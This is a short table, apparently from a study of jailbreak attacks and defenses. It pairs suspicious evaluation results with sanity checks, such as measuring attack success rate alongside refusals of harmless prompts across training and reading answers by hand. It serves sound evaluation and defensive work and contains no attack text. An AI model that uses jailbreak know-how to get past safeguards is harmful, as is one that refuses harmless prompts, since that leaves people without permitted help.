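| Jailbreaks succeed less often than direct requests | Harmless questions with the same jailbreak text added |
| A rival method looks unusually bad | Its scores in the paper that introduced it |
| Each method appears at only one checkpoint | ASR and refusals of harmless prompts at several points in training |
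| The refusal count relies on typical phrases | A person's reading of a sample of answers, including any that say only "I do not agree with this statement" |
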